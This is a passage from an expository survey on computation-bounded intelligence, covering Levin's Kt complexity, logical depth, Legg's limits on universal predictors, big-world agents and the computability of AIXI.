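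The logarithm comes from Levin's program search, which divides computing time among programs according to their length. A program of $|p|$ bits gets a share of about $2^{-|p|}$, so one that needs $t$ steps finishes after about $2^{|p|}\,t$ steps of the whole search. The logarithm of that number is $|p| + \log_2 t$, so Kt measures how long this search would take to produce the string. Speed priors apply a similar idea to hypotheses about the world, giving less weight to those that take long to compute.

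Kt is computable, unlike $K$. A program that prints a stored copy of a string gives an upper bound on the string's Kt, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time fall below that bound. Oliveira (2019) notes in *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity* that trying them all takes time exponential in the length of the string. The proof that $K$ is uncomputable uses a short program that searches for the first string of complexity above $m$, and so describes that string in fewer bits than its complexity allows. Kt also counts the logarithm of the search time. If the search takes at least $2^m$ steps, this adds $m$ or more to the total, and the contradiction disappears.

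It was still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm for Kt exists when Brandt (2024) wrote *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*. Counting time can also make useful laws fail. For ordinary complexity, the shortest description of a pair of strings is about as long as the shortest description of one plus the shortest description of the other given the first. *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) proves that this law fails for a version of Kt that lets programs make random choices.

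### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett wanted to measure how much computation went into an object. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't do this, because it is highest for random strings, which anyone can produce by tossing a coin. Bennett's first idea, which *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts, was to take the running time of the shortest program. But a slightly longer program may be much faster, so a more useful definition allows a margin of $s$ bits:

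$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min\{t : \text{some program of at most } K(x) + s \text{ bits outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}$$

The string in the table has a depth of $2^{70}$ steps with no margin and $2^{30}$ with a margin of ten bits. With a margin of 830 bits, the stored copy qualifies, so the depth falls to $2^{10}$.

Random strings and rows of zeros are both shallow. The shortest program for a random string is little more than a stored copy, which prints quickly, and a short loop prints the zeros just as easily. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to produce from any description nearly that short. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, gives the example of a mathematics book. All its theorems follow from a few initial definitions, so its complexity is very low, but deriving them again would take a long time. Bennett suggests the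 second million digits of pi as another candidate, since they look random and we know no short, fast program for them. Nobody had proved them deep, however, and such a program might exist.

Some strings are provably deep. A short program can simulate all computations of fewer than $2^N$ steps and then print the first $N$-bit string that those computations are very unlikely to produce from random input. Such a string must exist, because the fast computations can't give a high probability to all $2^N$ strings. By construction, the only short programs for this string are slow. Bennett acknowledges that the program above would take an absurd amount of time to run.

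Bennett describes depth as "the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history". Formally, an object is deep when nearly all the random programs that produce it run for a long time. Age alone doesn't make an object deep. An old rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its ageing, while a fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of long evolution.

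Antunes and colleagues prove, for a close variant of the definition above, that increasing the margin by one bit can reduce the depth by more than any computable function of the string's length. With no margin, no computable function of the length bounds the depth, but with a margin of about the string's length, the depth is at most the time needed to print a stored copy. Going from one margin to the other takes about as many one-bit steps as the string has bits. If a computable function bounded the reduction at every step, adding up the reductions would give a computable bound on the depth with no margin, which is impossible.

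Depth is not computable either. A string that appears random and shallow may be the output of a short program that is still running, and we can't tell in general whether that program will stop. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) sets out a related measure, computational depth, which fixes the time instead of the margin:

$$\text{depth}^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x)$$

The computational depth of $x$ is the number of extra bits of program needed to produce $x$ within $t$ steps. In the table, a limit of $2^{30}$ steps requires ten extra bits and a limit of a million steps requires 830. Computational depth is uncomputable because its definition includes $K(x)$. *Feasible Depth* replaces the unlimited programs in Bennett's definition with finite-state machines or polynomial-time algorithms, and both random and trivial sequences are still shallow under the new definitions.

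### Length on one machine, work on another

These measures assume one machine that runs every program and has nothing stored in advance. A real agent starts with code, data and the results of earlier calculations, which affect how long its next task takes. Sunehag therefore generalises depth to a system that starts with a stored state. In a chess engine, this state may include the program and a book of openings. The system receives a task, such as a board position, and may also receive an input of limited length, such as a hint.

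The least work $w(k)$ is the smallest amount of computation with which the system can reach a required standard, given the most useful input of at most $k$ bits. It can't increase with $k$, because every input allowed under a tighter limit remains available under a looser one. Work-bounded complexity reverses the question. It is the length of the shortest input with which the system can reach the standard using at most $w$ units of work:

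$$K(w) = \min\{k : w(k) \le w\}$$

Depth is the least work needed when $k$ is the length of the shortest program for an acceptable answer plus a small margin. The margin has to be small because a longer input could contain the answer itself. If the system only runs programs on the reference machine and has nothing stored, this depth is essentially Bennett's logical depth, and work-bounded complexity becomes time-bounded complexity.

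Sunehag measures the length of the shortest program on a fixed universal machine but counts work on the system under study. For example, one chess engine might have a table of endgames and another might not. If each engine supplied its own measure of length, adding the table could change both the description length and the work needed to use the description. With a common reference machine, the description length is the same for both engines, so any difference in work at the same input limit comes from the table.

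The choice of reference machine still matters. If another machine changes description lengths by at most $c$ bits, the depth with margin $s$ on one machine lies between the depths with margins $s - c$ and $s + c$ on the other. These bounds can be far apart, because changing the margin by one bit can make an enormous difference to running time.

Sunehag illustrates the exchange between length and work with a search. The task comes with a checking program that accepts exactly one string of $n$ bits. The system takes a hint of up to $n$ bits and tests every $n$-bit string that begins with the hint, in numerical order. Each test costs one unit of work. Sunehag makes the target a row of ones, which comes last, so the system has to test every candidate. With $k$ bits of help, the least work is

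$$w(k) = 2^{n-k}$$

For $n = 40$, the system needs $2^{40}$ tests without help, or about 1.1 trillion. With 20 bits of help it needs about a million, and with all 40 bits it needs one. To stay within a limit of 1,000 tests, it needs 31 bits of help, which leave 512 candidates, because 30 bits would leave 1,024.

In this example, the bits of help plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tests always add up to 40. Levin's Kt uses the same trade-off, one bit for each halving of time. The trade-off depends on the search procedure, since one that tried the row of ones first would succeed on its first test with no help.

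### Stored tables and shortcuts

The chess endgame table is a practical example of the same exchange. The rules of chess determine whether each position with few pieces left is a win, a loss or a draw, so a short program can generate the whole table. Generating it takes extensive computation, which makes the table deep despite its low complexity. An engine with enough space to store the table can look up a result instead of searching for it.

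A tight length limit may rule out storing the table, and a tight time limit may rule out generating it during a game, so an engine under both limits may have to play without it. Sunehag counts the work of building the table separately from the work of using it, because a table built once helps in every later game. The benefit also depends on what other help the engine has. If a hint already gives the best move, the table may save no work.

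It would be a mistake to conclude that saving time always takes more storage. Sunehag's counterexample is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1. Under the rule numbered 102, a cell's next value is 0 if it and its right-hand neighbour are equal, and 1 if they differ:

$$a_i(t+1) = a_i(t) \oplus a_{i+1}(t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means addition in which $1 + 1 = 0$. Direct simulation finds one cell's value after $T$ steps by starting with $T+1$ cells and calculating a row one cell shorter at each step. That takes $T(T+1)/2$ updates, or 524,800 when $T$ is 1,024.

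There is a much quicker way when $T$ is a power of two. Suppose three neighbouring cells hold $p$, $q$ and $r$. After one step, the first two hold $p \oplus q$ and $q \oplus r$. The second step adds these together, and the two copies of $q$ cancel:

$$(p \oplus q) \oplus (q \oplus r) = p \oplus r$$

Two steps thus have the same effect as one step that skips a cell. Applying this result to itself gives a formula for four steps, then eight, and so on:

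$$a_i(T) = a_i(0) \oplus a_{i+T}(0)$$

Simulating four steps from the cells 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 takes ten updates and gives 1. The formula gives the same answer by adding the first and last cells. For 1,024 steps, a program only needs to scan the row once, store the two end cells and add them. For about a million steps ($2^{20}$), one scan of about a million cells replaces roughly 550 billion updates.

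The program for this shortcut has a fixed length, however long the row is, and stores no past results. In Sunehag's formal version, the simulator and the shortcut occupy a field of the same width, so the better method saves time without adding length. The search example, by contrast, involves a trade-off between length and time.

Someone still has to find the method and show that it is correct. Checking its answer by direct simulation would take as long as the simulation it was meant to replace, so the method saves time only if there is another reason to trust it, such as the proof above.

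### Agents with a limited work budget

AIXI's formula ignores how much computation it takes to choose an action. Sunehag objects that even an environment with a short description may take a lot of computation to predict. The formula therefore gives no advantage to doing a calculation once and reusing the result, which can matter a great deal to an agent with limited computing time.

Sunehag's own framework is closer to Hutter's AIXItl, which also limits both length and work. Sunehag defines a system's grasp as the standards it can reach at each work budget, given a limit on the length of additional input for the current task. AIXItl instead limits the length of the candidate program itself. Sunehag also studies agents whose stored state changes as they work. This state may contain programs, learned parameters, data and unfinished calculations. The work budget covers reading observations,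 deciding what to compute, updating beliefs, and saving or using results.

An agent can save many steps by reusing earlier work. Suppose it sees a string that grows by one bit at a time, and after each new bit it must report whether the number of ones is odd or even. Starting again from the beginning takes $n+1$ steps for a string of $n$ bits, or 1,001 steps for a thousand bits. If the agent has kept its previous answer and its place in the string, it needs only two steps, one to read the new bit and one to report.

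Keeping a result isn't always worthwhile, because building and maintaining it also take work. Suppose a component takes 1,000 units of work to build and one unit per task to maintain, and saves five units on each task it helps with. If it helps on every task, it will have saved as much work as it required after 250 tasks. If it helps only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it saves just 50 units over the first thousand tasks but requires 1,000 units of maintenance, and the gap keeps growing. An agent with limited storage also has to consider what else it could keep in the same space.

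## How long must a program be to succeed in a complex world?

In some environments an agent cannot work out the right actions, so its program succeeds only if it already contains them. Suppose an environment holds a secret sequence of $n$ random bits. The agent takes $n$ actions, each 0 or 1, and observes nothing until the end, when it earns a reward of 1 if every action matched the secret and 0 otherwise.

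Because it observes nothing, a program takes the same $n$ actions every time, so it can succeed in at most one of the $2^n$ possible environments. There are fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits. Even if each of them succeeded in a different environment, together they would cover less than this fraction of the total:

$$\frac{2^{n-k+1}}{2^n} = 2^{1-k}$$

With $k = 20$, programs at least 20 bits shorter than the secret succeed in fewer than one environment in 524,288. In nearly every environment of this kind, a program must therefore be about as long as the secret to succeed. More running time doesn't help. Acting at random doesn't help either, because a randomised program's chances of success in the $2^n$ environments add up to at most 1.

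### Learning instead of storing

Feedback can remove the need for a long program. Suppose the secret has 40 bits and the agent can attempt the same environment repeatedly. If the agent learns only whether each attempt succeeded, a short program can try every sequence, which may take $2^{40}$ attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. If the environment instead reports how many actions were right, the program can start with 40 zeros and change one action at a time. Each change raises or lowers the count by one, so after 41 attempts the agent has the whole secret.

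The same program works for every secret. It needs working memory to store the bits it has found, but a cap on description length applies only to the program the agent starts with, not to what it records later.

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes a small program that learns to predict any sequence that eventually repeats. It checks whether the bits so far consist of $a$ arbitrary bits followed by a repeating block of $b$ bits, trying small values of $a$ and $b$ first, and predicts that the first pattern that fits will continue. If the block is a random string of a million bits, any program that generates the sequence needs about a million bits. The predictor is only a few lines long, but it stops making mistakes after enough repetitions.

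### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

It would be convenient if one short program could learn everything in this way. A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that takes the bits seen so far, always halts, and outputs a guess at the next bit. Legg asks only that it predict computable sequences, those that some program can print forever. Even so, every predictor $p$ fails on some computable sequence, and we can construct it by always choosing the opposite of what $p$ predicts:

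$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{nothing}), \quad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \quad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1 x_2), \quad \ldots$$

By construction, $p$ gets every bit wrong. The sequence is computable because a program can print it by running $p$ on the bits printed so far, flipping the answer, printing the result and repeating. This program consists of $p$ and a loop, and the loop has the same length $c$ whatever $p$ is. If $\omega$ is the sequence, then

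$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

where $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as $p$.

The defeating sequence can be very simple. For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 when they are tied. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The bits are now tied again, so the pattern repeats, and the predictor gets every bit of 101010… wrong.

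Hilary Putnam first used this kind of argument, known as diagonalisation, against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine and offered a proof that none could exist. Making the predictor random doesn't avoid the problem, because the loop can estimate the predictor's probabilities and print the less likely bit each time, so the predictor does no better than guessing.

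Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which weights programs by length much as AIXI does, learns every computable sequence. The construction above does not contradict this only because the predictor is uncomputable, so the sequence built against it need not be computable either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that a more general version of Putnam's argument still refutes the claim that the predictor is universal, because two computability requirements on a universal predictor conflict.

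A length limit therefore restricts what a predictor can learn, because no predictor learns every sequence whose complexity is at most its own plus the constant $c$. For example, a predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits fails on at least one sequence with a complexity of at most $1{,}000 + c$ bits.

A similar result holds for time. If $p$ takes $t$ steps to make a prediction, another program can make the opposite prediction in slightly more. If a predictor runs in time polynomial in the number of bits seen, so does the version with its answers flipped. Each polynomial-time predictor therefore gets every bit wrong on some sequence that another predicts perfectly, so none can master every sequence that the class can predict. With a fixed limit of $t$ steps, the program that succeeds may need slightly more than $t$. Legg adds that the same reasoning applies to memory, or to any other resource,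 as long as flipping one bit uses little of it.

The construction also works for agents. An environment can contain a copy of an agent program and give a reward for every action that the program would not take. That program receives no reward, while another program that runs it and always takes a different action receives the maximum.

### Powerful predictors must be long

Legg says that a predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The definition sets no limit on computing time or on how long learning may take. Under these generous terms, Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity at most $n$ must itself have complexity of at least about $n$:

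$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

The predictor $p$ fails on some sequence of complexity at most $K(p) + c$. Since $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the sequence it fails on must have complexity greater than $n$, so $K(p) + c > n$.

A predictor only slightly longer than this minimum exists. It stores $h$, the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that print infinite sequences. To predict the next bit after $k$ bits, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then copies the next bit from the first of these, in a fixed order, whose output matches the sequence so far. Once $k$ is large enough, only the programs with infinite output print $k+1$ bits, and those that print the wrong sequence no longer match.

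Storing $h$ takes about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 1,021 bits for $n = 1{,}000$, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. The predictor uses $h$ to decide when to stop waiting for programs that may never print another bit. No program can calculate $h$ from $n$. If one could, the predictor would need to store only $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and it would be shorter than Legg's lower bound.

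These results concern predictors that must predict a whole class of sequences. Some single sequences also require a long predictor, although most of the examples so far did not. Legg constructs such a sequence by combining all predictors shorter than $n$ bits into a larger one, which always copies the prediction of whichever has made the fewest mistakes. The sequence is chosen so that this prediction is wrong at every step. Since there are finitely many predictors, the lowest error count among them must keep rising, so every one of them makes infinitely many mistakes. The sequence has a complexity of only about $n$ bits, plus a term that grows with $\log_2 n$.

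### Hard sequences are slow sequences

Such sequences are very slow to compute. Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print with the $n$-th bit appearing in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all $n$ beyond some point. After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps. It then follows the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces the bits so far and prints at least one more. Eventually it settles on a correct program or on others that agree with it.

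Every program that computes a sequence requiring a long predictor must therefore exceed the $2^n$ limit again and again. The same holds if the limit is $2^{2^n}$, or any other growing function that a program can compute, though the short predictor would then be slower still. With the $2^n$ limit, the short predictor may already need about $2^{62}$ steps, or $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, to predict the bit after the first 30.

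This greatly weakens the case that a complex world requires a long program, at least when computing time is unlimited. Legg's short predictor can learn, by brute force, to predict any world whose events a computer could calculate at a reasonable speed. But it is useless under a realistic time limit, and a program that has to answer quickly may need to store much of what the short one would recompute. Legg notes that the problem is trivial when only the sequence's generator has limited time, and much harder to analyse when the predictor does too.

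### Power that nobody can prove

Legg also shows that the most powerful predictors cannot be proved to be that powerful. For any consistent formal system rich enough to express the statement "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$", there is a number $m$ such that, for every $n$ above $m$, the system cannot prove this statement about any predictor $p$, even though it is true of infinitely many.

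The proof resembles the one that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose the system contained such a proof for some large $n$. A short program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first that establishes the statement for some $p$, and output that $p$. This program needs a fixed number of bits to describe the formal system and about $\log_2 n$ bits to record $n$, so it would be a short description of $p$. For large $n$, this contradicts the fact that $p$ has a complexity of at least about $n$. Legg estimates that $m$ would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

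Legg's theorem rules out a proof that a predictor has one very demanding property, which must hold even for sequences that would take any computer too long to print. This is narrower than Legg's conclusion that extremely powerful prediction algorithms cannot be discovered mathematically, and that their development must at some point become mainly experimental. Weaker guarantees can still be provable, as Legg's own proof about the short predictor shows. Someone could also write down a predictor that has the full property without being able to prove that it does.

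Legg extends both limits to agents that learn from rewards, arguing that such an agent must predict, explicitly or implicitly, which actions will bring reward. This holds for an agent that must succeed in every environment up to a given complexity, because some of those environments just reward correct predictions. But an agent in one particular environment may need to predict very little. If the same action always earns the full reward, a tiny program that repeats it performs perfectly, however unpredictable its observations are.

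### Fewer programs need fewer tests

A tight length limit excludes programs that some environments require, but it also makes the remaining programs easier to compare. Suppose a designer can draw environments at random from the distribution $P(E)$ and run every program in a copy of each one. Each run is an episode that ends within a time limit and earns a score between 0 and 1. The designer estimates a program's true score $V(p)$ by its average over $N$ independent episodes. For any one program, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that this average is off by $\varepsilon$ or more:

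$$\Pr\big(|\text{average} - V(p)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

The chance that at least one estimate is this far off can't exceed the sum of the chances for all the programs, a fact known as the union bound. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ programs of at most $l$ bits. To keep the total chance of failure below $\delta$, it is therefore enough that $2^{l+1} \cdot 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2} \le \delta$, which gives

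$$N \ge \frac{(l+2)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

About 140,000 episodes are enough to estimate the scores of all programs of up to $l = 1{,}000$ bits at once, to within 0.05 and with 99% confidence. Estimating a single program's score would take about 1,060 episodes, so testing up to $2^{1001}$ programs takes only about 132 times as many. If the designer picks the program with the highest average, its true score is at most 0.1 below the best in the class, because its own estimate and the best program's can each be off by 0.05.

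At this accuracy, each extra bit of allowed length adds about 139 episodes. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds fewer than 2,000 episodes, but halving the error quadruples the number required. If switching to another reference machine means raising the length limit by 5,000 bits to keep the same programs, the bound rises by about 693,000 episodes.

The argument fails without a length limit, because a long enough lookup table can store the right actions for any finite set of test episodes and get the best possible average on them, even if it does badly on all others. According to Sterkenburg, a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and cause failure in others. A length limit is one such assumption. Raising the limit allows programs that may score higher, but the designer then needs more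 episodes to identify them.

The bound covers the number of episodes but not computing time. Running $2^{1001}$ programs is impossible, so a designer also needs a learning method that doesn't try them all.

### Learning a nearly optimal program

Russell and Subramanian call the best program for a given machine bounded optimal, and they show how a learning method could come close to it. Their machine runs a sequence of decision procedures, each of which takes a known time and recommends an action of a certain average quality. At the deadline, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has. The designer knows the distribution of deadlines but has to learn both the procedures and their qualities from training episodes.

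For each possible running time, a learning algorithm looks for one good procedure. Russell and Subramanian rely on agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the form of the correct procedure and aims only to come close to the best one in a stated finite class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie had shown that, for some classes, the learned procedure is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\delta$. The number of episodes required is polynomial in the complexity limit, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The algorithm also estimates each procedure's quality to within $\varepsilon_q$, with probability $1-\delta_q$. The designer then puts the procedures in the order that looks best according to these estimates.

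Their Theorem 7 states that the resulting program $p$ falls short of the best program $p^*$ by at most

$$V(p^*) - V(p) \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$$

If $p^*$ consists of $m$ procedures, the chance that this bound fails is less than $m(\delta + \delta_q)$. For example, if the procedures are within 0.03 of the best and the estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, the program loses at most 0.05.

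To prove this, Russell and Subramanian first replace each procedure in $p^*$ with the learned procedure that has the same running time. This loses at most $\varepsilon$, because a program's score is a weighted average of its procedures' qualities. Errors in the estimates may then lead the designer to prefer a different arrangement. They can make the chosen program look better than it is by $\varepsilon_q$ and the rejected one look worse by $\varepsilon_q$, which accounts for the other term. Any learned procedure might end up in the chosen program, so the argument needs accurate estimates for all of them. Strictly, then, $\delta_q$ should be multiplied by the number of learned procedures instead of $m$.

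The theorem applies only to classes for which agnostic learning works, and the learning algorithm has to handle each of them. Russell and Subramanian present it mainly to illustrate how learning can converge on a bounded-optimal program.

### When the world contains the agent

All these results treat the agent and its environment as separate, so the agent can be larger than its environment. But a real agent is part of its world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Embedded World-Models* that a complete model of the world would therefore have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself.

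Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024) is that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two reasons why more computing power need not close this gap. More powerful computers let agents sense the world in finer detail, and they let people deploy more complex agents, which become part of the world that each agent has to predict.

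Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define an agent's capacity as the amount of information about its history that its internal state can hold. This is a limit on memory, and a short program can have a lot of memory. They propose that in a big world, extra capacity should always improve performance substantially. In their simplest case, the lowest achievable prediction error is proportional to $1/c$ for capacity $c$. They also require that the best agent of any finite capacity never stop learning.

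An agent with little memory may have to keep learning even in a world that never really changes. Suppose, for example, that a world has ten random blocks of 100 bits. It repeats the first block a thousand times, then the second a thousand times, and so on through the tenth, before starting again with the first. An agent with room for one block can learn each block the first time it appears in each run and predict the remaining repeats, making about 50 mistakes per 100,000 bits. If it stops learning after the first block, it predicts only about 55% of bits correctly. An agent with room for all ten blocks could stop learning after one full cycle without losing accuracy.

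Kumar and colleagues prove that an agent's prediction error has two parts, one from discarding information that would have helped with later predictions and one from failing to take in useful information when it arrives. An agent with limited capacity has to balance the two. They suggest Rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, as an example of a big world when the agent sees only some of the cells. When they trained neural networks to predict it, the error fell as the networks got deeper, in roughly the pattern they require of a big world.

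### An agent made of the world's own cells

Explicit capacity limits can be arbitrary and hard to measure. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) therefore derive the limit from the agent's place in the world. Their world is a computation on an unlimited number of cells, and it can simulate any algorithm. Every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. Conway's Game of Life is one such world. Each square of an infinite grid is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

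An agent in this world is a finite group of cells. Some receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold its internal state. An agent with 100 internal cells of two colours has at most $2^{100}$ internal states, so it cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. A larger agent would still have a finite number of states, while the surrounding world has no such limit.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let $b_{\text{past}}$ be the agent's inputs and outputs so far and $b_{\text{future}}$ those over the next $T$ steps. Interactivity is the number of bits that knowing the past saves in describing the future:

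$$I_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero, because its future is simple anyway. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

Their first theorem is that the highest achievable interactivity grows in proportion to the agent's capacity $C$. It lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$, up to constants, for some fraction $\alpha$ below 1. The upper bound depends on the claim that an agent can't generate behaviour more complex than itself. This is sound if the agent observes only its own actions. If it also observes the outside world, the constant must include the complexity of those observations, which may far exceed $C$. For example, a tiny agent that repeatedly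 sees the same random million-bit string has an interactivity of about a million bits.

Interactivity is uncomputable, so the agent needs a computable substitute. Lewandowski and colleagues give it a predictor of its own future behaviour and measure how much larger the prediction errors would be if the predictor stopped learning now. Their second theorem is that an agent maximising this quantity is limited by its capacity and, if it stops learning, does worse than it could. For the predictor, the need to keep learning follows almost directly from the definition, because the difference in errors is zero if the predictor never changes. For the policy, the argument is that fixed behaviour eventually becomes predictable, which leaves the predictor nothing more to learn.

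The original measure is less closely tied to learning. An agent that replays a stored random string over and over has high interactivity even though it doesn't adapt to anything. In their proof for simple automata, Lewandowski and colleagues count any change of internal state as learning, so the agent would qualify just by keeping track of its place in the string.

In the experiments, the agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor learns to forecast the actions while a neural network chooses them, looking ten steps ahead to maximise the learning gain. Networks with a standard nonlinear function between their layers soon failed to sustain any interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Purely linear networks sustained interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which a fixed linear predictor can follow only for a short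 time. Adding layers to the linear networks raised interactivity considerably, while widening them helped only a little.

The networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that instability in their training method may partly explain why the nonlinear ones failed. The task has no outside world and no reward other than interactivity, so it tests whether a learning method can keep adapting, but not how much reward an agent of a given size loses in a world larger than itself.

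## Which guarantees survive when the ideal agent must be computable?

AIXI has unlimited computing capacity, and no program can carry it out. But a program can sometimes approach an answer it can't compute outright, so it matters how far AIXI is from being computable and what happens to its guarantees when we replace it with an agent a computer could run.

### Degrees of uncomputability

A function is computable if some program halts on every input and prints the right output. It is limit computable if some program keeps printing guesses that eventually settle on the right output (or, for a real number, converge to it), even if we can't tell when they have. For example, to guess whether a program halts, we can run it and answer "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". The answer changes at most once, so it ends up right, but we can never rely on a "no". Kolmogorov complexity is limit computable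 in the same way.

Even a program that may keep changing its answer cannot answer some questions, such as whether a given program halts on every input. Logicians rank these questions by imagining a computer with an oracle, a device that correctly answers every question of some kind. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem can compute exactly the limit-computable functions. The next level needs an oracle for the halting of computers that already have the first oracle, and so on. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) place Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI on this scale, where $\Delta_1$ means computable, $\Delta_2$ means limit computable, and $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ lie beyond. They hold that an ideal agent should be at worst limit computable, since otherwise nothing we could run would approximate it.

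Solomonoff's predictor meets this standard. Its prior gives a string $x$ the weight $M(x)$, the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. We can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when it prints $x$. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and our estimate of it can rise or fall as we add programs. Suppose the programs found so far give 1/64 to $x1$ and 1/32 to $x$, so the prediction is 1/2. A 5-bit program that prints $x$ and then 0 adds 1/32 to the denominator alone, and the prediction falls to 1/4. Another 5-bit program that prints $x$ and then 1 adds 1/32 to both, and the prediction returns to 1/2. Both sums converge, so the predictions converge too.

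### Exact and near-optimal choice

An agent has to choose as well as predict, and choosing exactly can be harder. Suppose the agent knows its environment and can compute the value of each action to any number of digits. If going left is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.5, the choice is easy. If both are worth exactly 0.6, the agent can never stop computing, because a later digit might still show that one is slightly better. The exact choice is then only limit computable, which means the agent can favour left and switch if right proves better, but it never knows whether that will happen.

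An agent that accepts a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ avoids the problem. It computes each value to within $\varepsilon/2$ and takes the action with the highest estimate. Over its whole life, it must also keep the total loss from its choices below $\varepsilon$, for example by computing later values more accurately.

AIXI's choices are harder to compute because it averages over all environments. The table gives the lowest level at which Leike and Hutter show that each choice is possible.

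| Agent | Exactly best action | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never stops | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI with an endless life, original value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI with an endless life, revised value | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |

The original and revised values differ because some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing observations, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition for an endless life counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, while Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward when it arrives. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another earns 0.01 and lets the world continue with no further reward. The second action has the higher value under the original definition, and the first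 has the higher value under the revised one.

The revision also makes near-optimal AIXI limit computable. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the expected total, so a program can approach the total from below. Under the original definition, looking further ahead also removes futures that have ended, so the total can fall. No program can tell in general which futures will end.

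Near-optimal AIXI is limit computable, but a version of the diagonal argument shows that exact AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter show that no single program computes the optimal policy for every lifetime. They state the result this way because the optimal policy for any one lifetime is a finite table, which some program can store.

### What "computable in the limit" meant in 2000

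*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's 2000 paper introducing AIXI, described the agent's output as "computable in the limit". Fifteen years later, Leike and Hutter reported that AIXI is not limit computable. The earlier remark was about an agent that looks a finite number of cycles ahead. The values of its actions are limit computable, so a program can keep naming whichever action looks best, and it will settle on the right one if there is only one. The remark doesn't account for ties, where the estimates may change order forever. The program's guesses then need not settle, although every late guess is still one of the best actions.

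The later theorem shows that, for some reference machines, even a near-optimal AIXI with an infinite lifetime and the original value function is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove only that exact AIXI with a finite lifetime is uncomputable and lies no higher than $\Delta_3$, which leaves open whether it is limit computable.

The difference matters less in practice than it sounds. Hutter noted in 2000 that the convergence is extremely slow and of no direct use, and then looked for an agent with a fixed running time.

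### A mixture of short, fast models

Hutter's first bounded construction keeps AIXI's method of planning but limits the environment models to at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(x) = \sum_{\rho\,:\,|\rho| \le l,\ \text{time}(\rho) \le t} 2^{-|\rho|}\,\rho(x)$$

Each $\rho$ is a program that takes the agent's actions and computes the probability of a sequence $x$ of observations and rewards. The limits therefore apply to the agent's models of the world, not to the agent program itself. If the true environment is one of these models, the mixture gives every sequence at least $2^{-l}$ times its true probability. Hutter expected the resulting agent to outperform every agent that plans with a single model from the class.

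Many tasks fit within reasonable limits, such as classifying examples or predicting a sequence that follows an easily calculated rule. A game against a strong opponent may not fit, because the opponent is part of the environment and may be too slow to simulate. Hutter gives the chemistry of biological molecules as another hard case.

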